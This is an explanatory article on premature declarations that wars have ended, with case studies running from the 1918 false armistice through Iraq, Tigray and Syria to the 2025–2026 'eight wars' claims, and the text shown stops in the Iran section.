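# Premature declarations of victory in war and of solved problems in safety work

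## What is an endpoint claim, and when is it premature?

An endpoint claim is a public statement that a war, an epidemic or a hazard has ended, or that someone has solved a problem. Heads of government make such claims about wars, health authorities about outbreaks, and engineers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) about dangers in the systems they build. A claim is true if its criterion is met, meaning the observable condition that must hold for the thing to count as over. A premature declaration is an endpoint claim made before its own stated criterion is met. A late declaration is the opposite error, in which nobody announces the end until well after the criterion is met, or nobody ever does. Wars provide many examples of both errors, and a case from 1918 shows the first in its simplest form.

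### The false armistice

On 7 November 1918 the United Press, an American news agency, reported four days early that the First World War was over. Roy Howard, the agency's president, had cabled from the French port of Brest that the Allies and Germany had signed an armistice at 11 a.m. and that hostilities had ceased at 2 p.m. Crowds filled New York, the stock exchange closed, and by dusk ticker tape and torn-up telephone books lay ankle-deep in the streets, according to American Heritage's *An Early Armistice* (2025). In Britain the Reuters agency put out a similar bulletin and cancelled it within half an hour, but too late to keep many collieries in South Wales from closing for lack of miners, as James Smith recounts in The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918*.

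No armistice had been signed. House (1918), President Wilson's representative in Paris, informed Washington the same day in *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State* that the German delegates would not meet Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, until five in the afternoon, six hours after the signing Howard had reported. In its headline the next day, the Atlanta Semi-Weekly Journal (1918) reported that the State Department was denying the armistice and the United Press was still standing by it.

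Lieutenant Colonel Cabot Ward, an American intelligence officer in France, traced the mistake within two days. *G-2 Tracks Origins of the False Armistice* (Stewart, 2023) summarises his report. German headquarters had sent a wireless message about a cease-fire that afternoon to let its delegates cross the front. The cease-fire applied only to the French sector where they would cross, but, as The Baron notes, the message did not make this clear. Officers who intercepted it thought the cease-fire was general and concluded that Germany had signed an armistice. The news then passed by telephone and telegraph through American offices in Paris to Admiral Henry Wilson, the US naval commander at Brest, who gave it to Howard.

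Howard got his story from an admiral, and House investigated and concluded that the United Press "was not at fault". A claim can therefore be well sourced and still premature, because the definition depends on whether the claim was false, not on whether the speaker was careless. But better checks were available. Ward doubted the news as soon as he heard it. He knew that the Germans had left Berlin only the evening before, and he thought it inconceivable, given the state of the roads, that they could already have arrived, negotiated and signed. Washington received the same false report that morning from its military attaché in Paris, and the Secretary of State, Lansing (1918), in *The Secretary of State to the Special Representative (House)*, asked for confirmation before publishing it.

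### Reports, forecasts, decisions and acts

Howard's cable was a report, and the facts refuted it. Many declarations that a war is over use similar words for a different purpose. Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force, meaning how the speaker intends the audience to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. It also borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper uses his to decide what goes into the cart. The detective's list is a record of what went in, so it is wrong if it doesn't match the cart.

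Two kinds of endpoint declaration, reports and forecasts, are like the detective's list in that they are true or false depending on the facts. A report is a claim that the fighting has stopped, and a forecast is a claim that it will not return. The facts that settle a forecast come later.

A decision works like the shopper's list. On 31 August 2021, Biden announced that the night before, "the United States ended 20 years of war in Afghanistan" (*Remarks by President Biden on the End of the War in Afghanistan*, 2021). In the same speech, he said that in April he had "made a decision to end this war" and that the decision came with a date for the troops to leave (CNN, *Biden Addresses the Nation on End of the Afghanistan War*, 2021). Critics can call that decision wise or foolish, and anyone can check whether Biden carried it out, but the decision itself can't be true or false.

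The remaining kind is an act meant to bring about the end. At noon on 31 December 1946, President Truman ended the "period of hostilities" of the Second World War in American law by proclaiming it over. Such an act depends on the speaker's authority. Without it, the act "misfires", in the philosopher J. L. Austin's term, as when a passer-by "names" a ship he has no right to name. When reporters asked Truman whether he had formally ended the war itself, he replied that only Congress could do that (press conference record, Truman Library, 1946). A leader who announces peace in the hope that the armies will comply is attempting the same sort of act with much weaker means. The announcement may work or fail, but it becomes false only if the leader also presents it as a description of what the armies are doing.

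Real speeches mix these kinds, often within a sentence. In December 2014 President Obama told Americans that the combat mission in Afghanistan was ending and that the war was "coming to a responsible conclusion". PHAP (2016), an association of humanitarian professionals, pointed out that hostilities were still going on more than a year later. Obama could decide to end the American combat mission, but his statement about the war was a forecast, and the Taliban had as much influence over the outcome as he did. It is fairest to classify each clause of such a speech separately. Otherwise a critic can call a decision false, or a speaker whose forecast has failed can claim he was only announcing a policy.

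### What a testable claim has to specify

Nobody can test a report or a forecast without knowing what has ended, by what criterion, in what territory or under what conditions, and for how long the end must hold. The German wireless message of 7 November was clear about what would stop and when, but left out where and for how long. The officers who intercepted it took it to mean everywhere and permanently.

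Someone who announced that the American war with Germany was over could have been right in 1945 or wrong in 1950, depending on what "the war" meant. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but in a proclamation of December 1946 Truman wrote that "a state of war still exists" (Truman, 1946). The proclamation affected 53 statutes, about twenty of them at once and most of the rest six months later, but left two national emergencies in place. The government wanted to remove a German national named Ludecke from the country under a 1798 law that applies during a "declared war". He argued that this power had lapsed when the fighting stopped. In June 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), observing that "War does not cease with a cease-fire order". Congress ended the state of war by a resolution of 19 October 1951, which Truman (1951) proclaimed five days later. The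 two countries had no final settlement until 1990, according to HLS PILAC, Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict.

Criteria vary just as much. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017), in *Indefinite War*, argue that international law gives too little guidance on when many armed conflicts end. For conflicts involving non-state armed groups, now the most common type, they draw four rival tests from existing law and scholarship.

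| Test | The conflict is over when | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way ratchet | the fighting is no longer intense enough, or the armed group no longer organised enough, to count as an armed conflict | a present fact |
| No more combat measures | military operations have come to a general close | a present fact |
| No reasonable risk of resumption | there is no reasonable risk that hostilities will resume | a forecast |
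| State-of-war throwback | the parties have reached a peaceful settlement | an agreement |

A lull in the fighting could satisfy the ratchet test and fail the other three. In December 2016 the Obama administration held that the United States was still in armed conflict with al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Lewis and colleagues note that this position is correct under some of the tests but not others. The choice of test matters a good deal because it affects, among other things, the legal power to keep holding certain detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

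The officers of 1918 went wrong on the third part, territory. For an engineered system, the counterpart of territory is the conditions of use. A hazard that is gone at the loads the engineers tested may still be present at higher ones. Duration is the hardest of the four parts to state for a war because, as HLS PILAC observes, people can rarely tell which shot was the last until well afterwards. Health authorities deal with the same difficulty by writing a waiting period without new cases into the rule. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Korean armistice of 1953 ended that war, since armistices traditionally only suspended hostilities. Decades without a return to full-scale fighting have not resolved the dispute, because it is about the criterion.

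When a speaker leaves out one of the four parts, different listeners will fill it in differently. Anyone who later judges the claim has to fill it in too, and should state which reading they used.

### Ending the fighting and ending the dispute

Claims about the end of a war are often ambiguous between what scholars of international relations call conflict termination and conflict resolution. Termination is the end of the fighting, while resolution is the removal of the dispute or hostility that caused it. In *How Do Wars End?*, a study for the French defence ministry's research institute, the military historian Hew Strachan (2026) builds on this distinction and describes termination as a bargain that the two sides strike while the war is still going on. One side must first recognize that it cannot win militarily. It then has reason to negotiate, because a settlement may save more of what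 it wanted than further fighting would. The winner has to offer terms that the loser prefers to fighting on. These may be generous, like Bismarck's to Austria in 1866, or no more than a promise to spare the lives of those who surrender.

That bargain doesn't require either side to give up its grievance, and it doesn't bind everyone who is able to fight. Strachan borrows the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's idea that government, army and people each have their own part in a war, and adds that each may be ready to stop at a different time. In 1870 the Prussians beat Napoleon III at Sedan and he accepted the result, but the French fought on without him. In 1918 the German government sought terms while its army denied that it had lost. A victory in the field is therefore weak evidence even of termination, which is the problem with President Bush's May 2003 speech on Iraq.

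The 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan shows the difference between termination and resolution. Strachan judged that it may have ended the war for the countries that had intervened but resolved nothing for the Afghans. Biden's statement that the United States had ended its war holds up because it was about the American war, though it would fail as a claim that Afghanistan's conflicts had been resolved.

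### Too early, too late, and the matter of relapse

Declaring an end too late attracts less ridicule than declaring it too early, but it can also do harm. Truman's 1946 proclamation, a legal act that also reported that hostilities had terminated, came some sixteen months after Japan's surrender. In his 1951 proclamation, Truman explained that the delay over Germany was longer because the United States had been waiting for a treaty with a united German state, which Soviet policy had prevented. He also mentioned the "disabilities affecting German nationals" that the delay had kept in force. HLS PILAC warns more generally that, as long as the law of war applies, the parties can claim legal grounds for force that peacetime law would not tolerate.

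How early or late a declaration is depends on the criterion. The American declaration of 1951 came six years after the fighting ended but 39 years before a final settlement. Officials who wait for more evidence, as those in Washington did on 7 November 1918, are less likely to announce a false peace but more likely to prolong wartime measures that are no longer needed.

A report that fighting has stopped is about the time when it is made, so a new war in a later decade cannot make it false. Wars end, in Strachan's words, "even if they can then restart years or decades later". People tend to conclude that the earlier announcement was premature when fighting returns years later, but the new fighting often does not show that.

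The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt made a serious argument for the other side in *The Shield of Achilles* (2002), which treated the wars from 1914 to 1990 as a single long war. On that view, the real armistice of 11 November 1918 was only a pause, and the crowds who cheered it were nearly as mistaken as those who had cheered four days before. Strachan answers that the treaties that ended the First World War did not make the Second inevitable, because events in between could have gone differently, such as the US Senate's refusal to ratify the Versailles treaty and Japan's invasion of Manchuria. The two sides also changed, with Russia as Britain's ally in both world wars and its adversary in the Cold War. He adds that long wars become visible only in retrospect, and that the Hundred Years War got its name in the nineteenth century. This last point is the strongest for judging endpoint claims,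 because nobody in 1918 could have checked an announcement against a "long war" that historians had yet to define.

Relapse does count against a claim that covered the period when it happened. A promise in November 1918 that Germany and France would not fight again for thirty years was a forecast, and the Second World War refuted it. If the forecast was only that renewed war was unlikely, a single relapse is weak evidence against it, and testing it requires checking how often such forecasts fail across many wars. A quick relapse can also be evidence that the fighting had never stopped. Strachan gives an example from Ukraine, where low-level fighting persisted in the Donbas after 2014 despite the claim that the Minsk accords had "frozen" the war. That claim was already false years before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

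## Which wars were declared over before they ended?

Discussions of premature victory declarations tend to cite the same few wars. These cases are famous because the declarations proved wrong, so they can show how such claims fail but not how often. To measure how often, researchers would have to count all wars that ended, including the many whose endings nobody had reason to question. The famous cases do allow a comparison between what leaders knew when they declared victory and what happened next.

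### Guerrilla war after the regular army's defeat

On 5 December 1900, a week after giving up command of the British army in South Africa, Lord Roberts told a packed town hall in Durban that the war "was now practically over". The audience cheered, according to the Evening Star's *How Natal Honored "Bobs"* (1901). Britain had been fighting since October 1899 against the Boers, Afrikaans-speaking farmers who had two independent republics, the Orange Free State and the Transvaal.

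Roberts had reasons for confidence. His army had entered the Free State's capital, Bloemfontein, in March 1900 and the Transvaal's capital, Pretoria, in June, both without resistance. More than 4,000 Free State fighters surrendered together that winter, and Roberts annexed both republics. He also had some intelligence about the enemy's morale. Asked later in Parliament what the government had known by 20 September about the chances of an early peace, the war secretary, Brodrick, mentioned an August dispatch and a single telegram (Hansard, 1901). In the telegram, Roberts said he had information that Kruger, the Transvaal's president, and Botha, its leading general, now thought further resistance hopeless. Botha was still fighting in October 1901, when he destroyed a British column at Bakenlaagte.

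The Boers had meanwhile changed tactics. Wessels (2011), in *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902*, describes a council of war on 17 March 1900, four days after Bloemfontein fell, where the leaders of both republics decided to stop defending a broad front and use small mounted units to attack the railways and the British rear. They hoped that a long and expensive war would turn British politics towards better terms. Two days after the British took Pretoria, General Christiaan de Wet raided three posts on the railway and captured 672 unwounded soldiers, with three of his own men wounded. From then on, the loss of a capital was a poor measure of the Boers' ability to fight, because they no longer depended on holding one.

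Roberts mentioned the guerrillas himself in Durban. When someone in the hall asked about the refugees waiting to go home, he answered that he had once set 10 October for their return but had found this "premature", because guerrillas cut the railway so often that the army could barely feed its own troops. The Spectator (1900) reported that a few days later he told a luncheon he was sure his successor, Lord Kitchener, would quickly end the guerrilla warfare. Roberts seems to have meant that the war was "practically over" except for the guerrillas, whom he considered a job for the police.

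On 13 December, eight days after the Durban speech, a Boer force overran a British camp at Nooitgedacht, west of Pretoria, killed 109 men and took at least 368 prisoners. Two nights later, while Roberts was still sailing home, other commandos invaded the Cape Colony. Kitchener eventually needed 240,000 troops and some 8,000 blockhouses and other armed posts. His men burned or blew up about 30,000 farmhouses, extending a policy that Roberts had begun, and held the families in camps. The war ended on 31 May 1902, almost eighteen months after Roberts spoke.

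The Evening Star's *The Death Roll in South Africa* (1901) printed a War Office return whose rows add up to 11,379 British deaths by the end of November 1900. The National Army Museum's *Boer War* gives 22,000 British and imperial dead for the whole war. The two figures may not cover the same forces, but they suggest that about half of the army's deaths came after its commander thought the war was practically won. The share of civilian deaths that came after that point was much larger. Wessels estimates that at least 31,000 white and 23,000 black inmates died in the camps, most of them while Kitchener was in command. The museum gives lower figures of 28,000 Boers and about half that number of black Africans.

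Roberts was right about who would win. Wessels argues that after their defeat at Paardeberg in February 1900 the Boers could only prolong the war. But a side that can't win can still refuse to stop. Strachan notes that peoples under Napoleon's occupation did so from 1807 onwards. The belief that the war was over may have helped to keep it going. According to *Lord Kitchener at Work*, a chapter in an anonymous history of the war, London recalled at least one of its two senior generals because it considered the war practically over. Botha and the Free State's president, Steyn, took the departures as a sign that Britain was losing its resolve.

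#### The Philippines

President Theodore Roosevelt was more careful when he declared the Philippine war over on 4 July 1902. The United States had taken over the Philippines from Spain and had been fighting Filipino nationalists since February 1899. American troops broke up the nationalists' regular army within the year, but the nationalists fought on as guerrillas. Roosevelt, who became president in September 1901, issued his proclamation only after Claro Guevarra, the last nationalist general on the island of Samar, had surrendered with his remaining 90 men in April 1902.

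In *Proclamation 483*, Roosevelt (1902) granted an amnesty, which was within his power. He also stated as fact that the insurrection against the United States "is now at an end" and that "peace has been established in all parts of the archipelago" except the country of the Moros, the Muslim peoples of the south. An order of the same date changed who ruled the islands by abolishing the office of military governor and making civilian officials the superior authority.

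The claim about the insurrection is fairly accurate. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philippine Insurrection* describes what came later as "sporadic minor uprisings", although some nationalists kept fighting. Macario Sakay, a veteran of the revolution against Spain, set up a new Tagalog Republic in 1902 with himself as president. The claim about peace is harder to defend. The historian Brian Linn, in an essay in *War Termination* (Moten, 2010), judges that Samar was "far from pacified" that July, with villagers, brigands and armed religious sects all quick to use violence. American officers had handed the island to civil government less than three weeks before the proclamation, after a campaign in which they burned crops and boats and forced tens of thousands of people into camps. The army went back in 1904 to help put down a revolt by the Pulahans, a religious movement, and stayed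 for almost three years.

Critics sometimes extend the charge to the fighting in the Moro country, which lasted much longer. *Named Campaigns*, a US Army list, includes an expedition under Captain Pershing in 1903, the battle of Bud Dajo in March 1906 and another campaign on the island of Jolo in June 1913. A historian can reasonably date the end of American war in the Philippines to 1913, but these campaigns do not refute Roosevelt's proclamation, because it expressly excluded the Moro country. The number of deaths in the conflict is uncertain. *Philippine–American War*, an archived wiki article, gives at least 200,000 Filipino civilian deaths but does not show how many came after the July 1902 announcement.

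#### Iraq

President George W. Bush gave a speech on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on 1 May 2003, about three weeks after American troops had captured Baghdad. He began by saying "Major combat operations in Iraq have ended", and went on to say that in "the battle of Iraq" the United States and its allies had prevailed. The full text is in the White House's *President Bush Announces Major Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003). The words "mission accomplished" were on a giant banner behind him but not in the speech, and the photograph of Bush in front of the banner became better known than what he said.

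Bush was fairly frank about what remained to be done. He told the crew "We have difficult work to do in Iraq", and said that parts of the country were still dangerous and that troops were still hunting for leaders of the old regime and for chemical and biological weapons. He said the move to democracy would take time and the coalition would stay until its work was done. The line "Our mission continues", which his defenders also quote, referred to al-Qaeda and the wider war on terror, which Bush said was not over. His tone about Iraq itself was one of completion. He said the tyrant had fallen, Iraq was free, and the sailors were going home after "a job well done".

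By announcing only the end of major combat, Bush also left himself legally free to keep holding prisoners of war and pursuing specific leaders. Dawn's *Major Iraq fighting over, says Bush* said that under the Geneva Convention, a victorious army must release its prisoners and halt operations against specific leaders once it declares a war over. The convention actually ties the release of prisoners to the end of active hostilities, not to a declaration, but a president who had announced the end of the war would have found it hard to argue that hostilities were still active.

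The banner included none of these qualifications, and nobody could tell from it whether the mission was the carrier's deployment, the overthrow of Saddam Hussein or the whole war. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, later told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had found a draft of the speech too conclusive and had it changed, but that the sign stayed. Five weeks after the speech, on 5 June 2003, Bush made the banner's claim himself. He told troops in Qatar that they had gone to remove a grave threat and liberate an oppressed people, and that "that mission has been accomplished". In January 2009, shortly before leaving office, he called the banner a mistake.

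By 1 May, the Iraqi army had collapsed, the government had fled, and the coalition held every large city. But nobody had surrendered on behalf of the Iraqi state, and Saddam remained free until December. The Irish Times' *Bush declares end of 'major combat' in Iraq* reported that an outbreak of violence had wounded seven American soldiers hours before the speech. In an interview for The World's *How wars end part I*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle compared the American view of war to football, with the enemy's capital as the goal line. He said that in a real war, a side that has lost the capital but does not accept the victor's politics can keep fighting by other methods. Many Iraqi Sunnis did so, and the insurgency grew into a civil war.

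About 140 American service members had died in Iraq by the day of the speech, 1 May 2003, and close to 4,500 had died by the time the last troops left in December 2011. According to BackStory's *Mission Accomplished*, a radio history programme, the great majority of Iraqi civilian deaths also came after that date in 2003.

Read strictly, Bush's claim that major combat had ended was defensible when he made it, because the war between two regular armies was over. As a forecast, it held for about a year and a half, until more than 10,000 American troops fought street by street for the city of Fallujah in November 2004. His statement that the allies had prevailed in the battle of Iraq is harder to excuse, since listeners would naturally take it to mean that the fight for the country was settled. Some soldiers took it that way too. Eric Atkinson, an officer in the Virginia National Guard, recalled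 on BackStory that for some weeks he felt strongly that the war was essentially over. Erica Beck, an army translator in Baghdad, was already filling in paperwork for going home. But Isaac Gunn, a naval aircrewman who had packed for six days and stayed about four months, noticed that for every ship coming back another was going out.

In August 2010, President Obama announced the end of the American combat mission in Iraq. It was the second such announcement in seven years. He withdrew the remaining troops in 2011, but American forces returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State.

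### The capital fell and the enemy regrouped

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, ordered his army into the northern region of Tigray on 4 November 2020 to fight the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). The party had its own experienced troops and had dominated Ethiopia's government for decades before Abiy took office. On 28 November he wrote on Twitter that "we have completed and ceased the military operations in the Tigray region". He based this on the capture of the regional capital, Mekelle. Less than an hour earlier, he had announced that federal troops fully controlled the city, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ethiopian military operation in Tigray is complete, prime minister says* (2020).

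Abiy announced that operations had ceased and also that they were complete. A government can decide to cease its operations, but whether they are complete depends on their aim, which here was to remove the TPLF's leaders and disarm their forces. Neither had happened. The leaders had left Mekelle with much of their army, and the TPLF's chairman said the same day that his side was not giving up. Eastern Mirror's *Ethiopian PM confirms full control of Tigray region's capital* (2020) reported another statement, in which Abiy described the "main operation" as successfully concluded. Like Roberts in South Africa, he treated what was left as police work, and he assigned the federal police to find the leaders.

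Good Morning America pointed out at the time that the way Mekelle had fallen spared its civilians a battle in the city but might lead to a long guerrilla war. The Tigrayan forces rebuilt themselves in the countryside and recaptured Mekelle on 28 June 2021, seven months after Abiy's announcement. By November they had advanced so far south towards Addis Ababa that the government declared a national state of emergency. They then retreated. A truce in March 2022 broke down in August, and on 2 November 2022 the two sides signed an agreement in Pretoria to stop fighting.

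The New Arab's *Ethiopia's Abiy says Tigray fighting 'completed' as army claims regional capital* (2020) reported that the conflict, then three weeks old, had already "left thousands dead". Nearly 44,000 people had fled to Sudan. Estimates of the death toll for the whole war vary widely because the government kept journalists and aid workers out of Tigray for long periods. Olusegun Obasanjo, the former Nigerian president who mediated the agreement for the African Union, estimated that up to 600,000 people died. Even if the true figure is far lower, nearly all of the deaths came after the operation was supposedly complete.

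Abiy's claim was more clearly wrong than Bush's. The Iraqi army did not come back, and the people who fought the Americans after May 2003 had to form largely new organisations. In Tigray, the same leadership returned with many of the same soldiers to Mekelle, the city whose capture had been the basis for Abiy's claim.

### Calling an enemy beaten while it can still attack

Muhammadu Buhari became president of Nigeria in May 2015 and gave his generals until the end of the year to defeat Boko Haram, the jihadist group that had been fighting the state in the north-east since 2009. On 24 December, the BBC published an interview in which he said that Nigeria had "technically won the war".

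Early in 2015 Boko Haram held a large part of Borno state, but by December troops from Nigeria and its neighbours had driven it out of most of the towns. Buhari argued that the group could no longer mount conventional attacks and had fallen back on bombs, and he said people were returning to their homes. Others could test his claim that the war was "technically" won by checking whether the group still attacked in force.

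Boko Haram's attacks contradicted Buhari's claim within days. On 27 and 28 December its fighters attacked Maiduguri, the capital of Borno, with rocket-propelled grenades and suicide bombers, killing dozens there and in a nearby town. At the end of January they burned the village of Dalori, a few kilometres from the city, and killed at least 65 people. The group split in 2016, and the faction loyal to the Islamic State became good at the kind of attack Buhari had ruled out. It overran an army base at Metele in November 2018 and was still capturing bases in 2025.

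Press reports in late 2015 commonly put the death toll since 2009 at about 17,000. The UN Development Programme later estimated that some 35,000 people had been killed directly by the end of 2020, and that several times as many had died from hunger and disease. The counts used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about as many people died violently in the five years after the announcement as in the six years before it.

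Buhari chose to measure success by how much territory the enemy controlled, and his army was doing well on that measure. When an insurgent group loses its towns, it also loses taxes, recruits and prestige, but it no longer has to defend those towns, as the Boers found in 1900.

### A claim that seemed to hold for seven years

Russia intervened in Syria in September 2015 to save the government of Bashar al-Assad. In March 2016 Vladimir Putin announced a withdrawal, saying his forces had largely achieved their task. On 11 December 2017 he flew to Khmeimim, the Russian air base in western Syria, and announced that Russian and Syrian forces had defeated the most capable group of international terrorists in the country. He ordered a large part of the Russian contingent home.

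The evidence for victory was better this time. Assad's army had retaken Aleppo, Syria's second city, a year earlier, and the Islamic State had lost almost all its territory in the country. But the fighting continued after Putin's statement. Rebels shelled Khmeimim itself on 31 December, killing two Russian servicemen. The Islamic State held its last village until March 2019, when a Kurdish-led force with American support captured it. The government and its allies kept fighting rebels around Damascus, in the south and in the north-western province of Idlib until Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire for Idlib in March 2020.

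After that the fronts hardly moved for more than four years. An observer in 2023 would probably have concluded that Russia had secured Assad's government. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, attacked from Idlib. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, three days short of seven years after Putin's announcement, and Assad fled to Moscow.

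Whether Putin's declaration of victory was premature depends on which claim is tested. He said that his forces had beaten terrorists, and the Islamic State's territorial state did collapse. He did not explicitly promise that Assad would survive, but the intervention was meant to keep Assad's government in power, and most people took the speech to mean that it had succeeded. On that reading, the speech was a forecast that depended, without saying so, on continued support from Russian aircraft and from fighters sent by Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. By late 2024, Russia was deep in its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The rebels in Idlib had remained an army, and they attacked when the forces that had held them back were weak or elsewhere.

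### Two declared victories that held

On 2 January 2009 the Sri Lankan army captured Kilinochchi, the administrative capital of the Tamil Tigers, who had been fighting since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east. President Mahinda Rajapaksa celebrated the victory and called on the Tigers to surrender, but he did not announce that the war was over. The army kept attacking for another four and a half months, until it had trapped the last of them on a small strip of coast with the navy offshore. On 17 May their international spokesman, Selvarasa Pathmanathan, announced that they would stop fighting. The army killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and Rajapaksa declared victory in parliament on 19 May. The Tigers have not fought since.

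Sri Lanka's 2009 claim that the fighting had ended has held, but the victory did not settle the Tamils' political demands. A panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general found in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the last months of the war, many of them from government shelling of areas where the government had told people to gather.

Angola's civil war, by contrast, ended after government troops killed Jonas Savimbi on 22 February 2002. Savimbi had led the rebel movement UNITA since before independence in 1975. UNITA's surviving commanders, short of food and ammunition, opened talks within weeks, and on 4 April the two armies' chiefs signed a ceasefire in Luanda, the capital. More than 80,000 UNITA soldiers went into camps with their families to disarm, and UNITA became an ordinary political party. The main war has not resumed, though a separate conflict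 with separatists in Cabinda, an oil-rich enclave to the north, continued at a low level.

In both countries the losing side's own leaders had said publicly that they were stopping, and they no longer had an army to resume the war. The British eventually reached the same position in South Africa. On 31 May 1902 the Boer delegates accepted terms by 54 votes to six, with about 21,000 men left in the field, many of them without horses or rifles. That peace held, apart from a short rebellion in 1914. In 1900, Roberts had only a second-hand report of what Kruger and Botha thought. Bush had no surrender, and Abiy had the TPLF's explicit statement that it would fight on. Roosevelt did have Guevarra's surrender, and his claim that the nationalist insurrection was over, which rested on that surrender, has held up better than the rest of his proclamation.

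Two successes picked in hindsight can't establish a rule, and Angola itself shows that a war may not be over when the enemy agrees to peace. Savimbi signed a peace agreement with the government in 1991, then went back to war in 1992 after losing an election. His movement, UNITA, signed another agreement in 1994, and full-scale war returned in 1998. Both times, UNITA had kept a large part of its army out of the disarmament camps.

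## What became of the eight wars that President Trump said he had ended?

People remember Roberts's speech in Durban and Bush's banner because the wars went on. A fairer test uses a list made before most of the outcomes were known, such as the one President Trump gave in 2025. "Yesterday I was saying seven, but now I can say eight," he told the Israeli parliament on 13 October, as quoted in the Associated Press's *With a truce in Israel, Trump now says he's ended eight wars* (2025).

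The White House's *President Trump Brokers Another Historic Peace Deal* (2025), published that August, lists the first seven: India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, Thailand and Cambodia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, Serbia and Kosovo, and Egypt and Ethiopia. Israel and Hamas became the eighth. On 18 August, when he was claiming to have ended six wars, Trump said that the parties "were all at war" and "I didn't do any ceasefires", according to Newsio's *Which seven wars has Trump claimed to have ended* (2025). If those remarks are taken as a criterion, each conflict must have been a war and must have ended with more than a truce.

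Three of the eight pairs were not at war when Trump stepped in. Egypt and Ethiopia have a long dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile, but it has never turned violent. In July 2025 Trump said "it's going to get solved", and his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, later listed it among the conflicts he "has now ended", as Al-Monitor's *Trump says he has solved many wars* (2026) notes. Serbia and Kosovo signed a limited economic deal in 2020, during Trump's first term, and the Associated Press found no threat of war between them in his second. Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought wars, most recently in September 2023, but Axios' *Here are the "8 wars" Trump says he deserves a Nobel Prize* (2025) notes that they weren't fighting when their leaders came to the White House in August 2025.

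| Pair | Fighting in 2025? | What the parties signed or announced | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Hamas | Yes | First phase of a peace plan, October 2025 | July 2026: truce nominally in force, Israeli attacks almost daily |
| Israel and Iran | Yes, 12 days in June | A ceasefire with no published text | December 2026: a new war, begun in February, has not ended |
| India and Pakistan | Yes, a few days in May | A ceasefire with no published text | Spring 2026: no new war, grievances unresolved |
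| Cambodia and Thailand | Yes, in July and December | Ceasefire agreements in July, October and December | December 2026: the last ceasefire is in force, both sides are arming |
| Congo and Rwanda | Yes | Peace agreements in June and December | Spring 2026: no settlement with the rebels who hold the territory |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | No | Joint declaration in August, treaty initialled | Spring 2026: core disputes still open |
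| Egypt and Ethiopia | No | Nothing | Spring 2026: relations worse than before |
| Serbia and Kosovo | No | Nothing in 2025 | Spring 2026: sporadic violence, recognition still in dispute |

The positions from spring 2026 come from *Ending wars or making deals*, in which Wise and Farquhar checked the list against a University of Edinburgh database of peace agreements. They found agreements from 2025 for only four of the eight pairs. The database leaves out ceasefires without a published text, which is why India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran are missing.

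### Two border wars and a rebellion

India attacked targets in Pakistan in May 2025 after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The ceasefire that followed is the best result among the five conflicts with fighting that year. Neither the Associated Press that December nor Wise and Farquhar the next spring reported more fighting between the two countries. The two governments disagree about who deserves credit. Pakistan recommended Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize, while India denied that trade talks with Washington played any part in the truce.

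Cambodia and Thailand fought for five days in July 2025, then agreed to an unconditional ceasefire in Malaysia. In late October they signed a fuller agreement in front of Trump, who said at the ceremony that he was "averaging one a month", according to The Independent. Heavy fighting broke out again in early December, and more than half a million people fled, according to the German broadcaster DW. A new ceasefire took effect on 27 December and has lasted much longer. In July 2026 Thai soldiers fired five warning shots after hearing gunfire from the Cambodian side, as Ch7 News' *ข่าวทหารไทย ยิงปืนเตือน กัมพูชา 5 นัด* reported, but this was far short of organised fighting. About 20,000 Cambodians still could not go home in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Cambodian PM Hun Manet calls for resuming demarcation with Thailand*. *Cambodia Plans $300Mln Arms Purchase in Case of Renewed Conflict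 With Thailand* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that on 4 December Hun Sen, the president of Cambodia's Senate, announced $300 million for weapons in case the war came back. He called this a "worst-case scenario" and said Thailand was arming for it too.

Fighting in eastern Congo never stopped, so Trump's claim to have ended the war there was false when he made it. The foreign ministers of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement at the White House in June 2025, and their presidents signed another in early December. Neither agreement included M23, the Rwanda-backed rebel group that is the main force fighting the Congolese army, and M23 said it would not abide by them. Within days of the second signing, it seized another city and then claimed to withdraw, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's ended eight wars. His numbers are off* (2025). Separate talks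 between Congo and M23 in Qatar had produced only a partial agreement by the end of 2025.

### Iran: obliterated, won, over, and still going

On 21 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had started eight days before. That night Trump said the enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, which lasted eight months despite some early violations.

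The claim about the nuclear sites concerned buildings, which were severely damaged. Many listeners took it to mean that Iran could no longer build a bomb, which was much harder to establish. UN inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, and American officials disagreed over whether the bombing had set Iran back by months or years. By October the White House was making a weaker claim, reported by Axios, that the strikes had stalled the programme. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, listed "no nukes" among the aims. The administration was evidently not acting as if it had destroyed the nuclear threat the previous summer.

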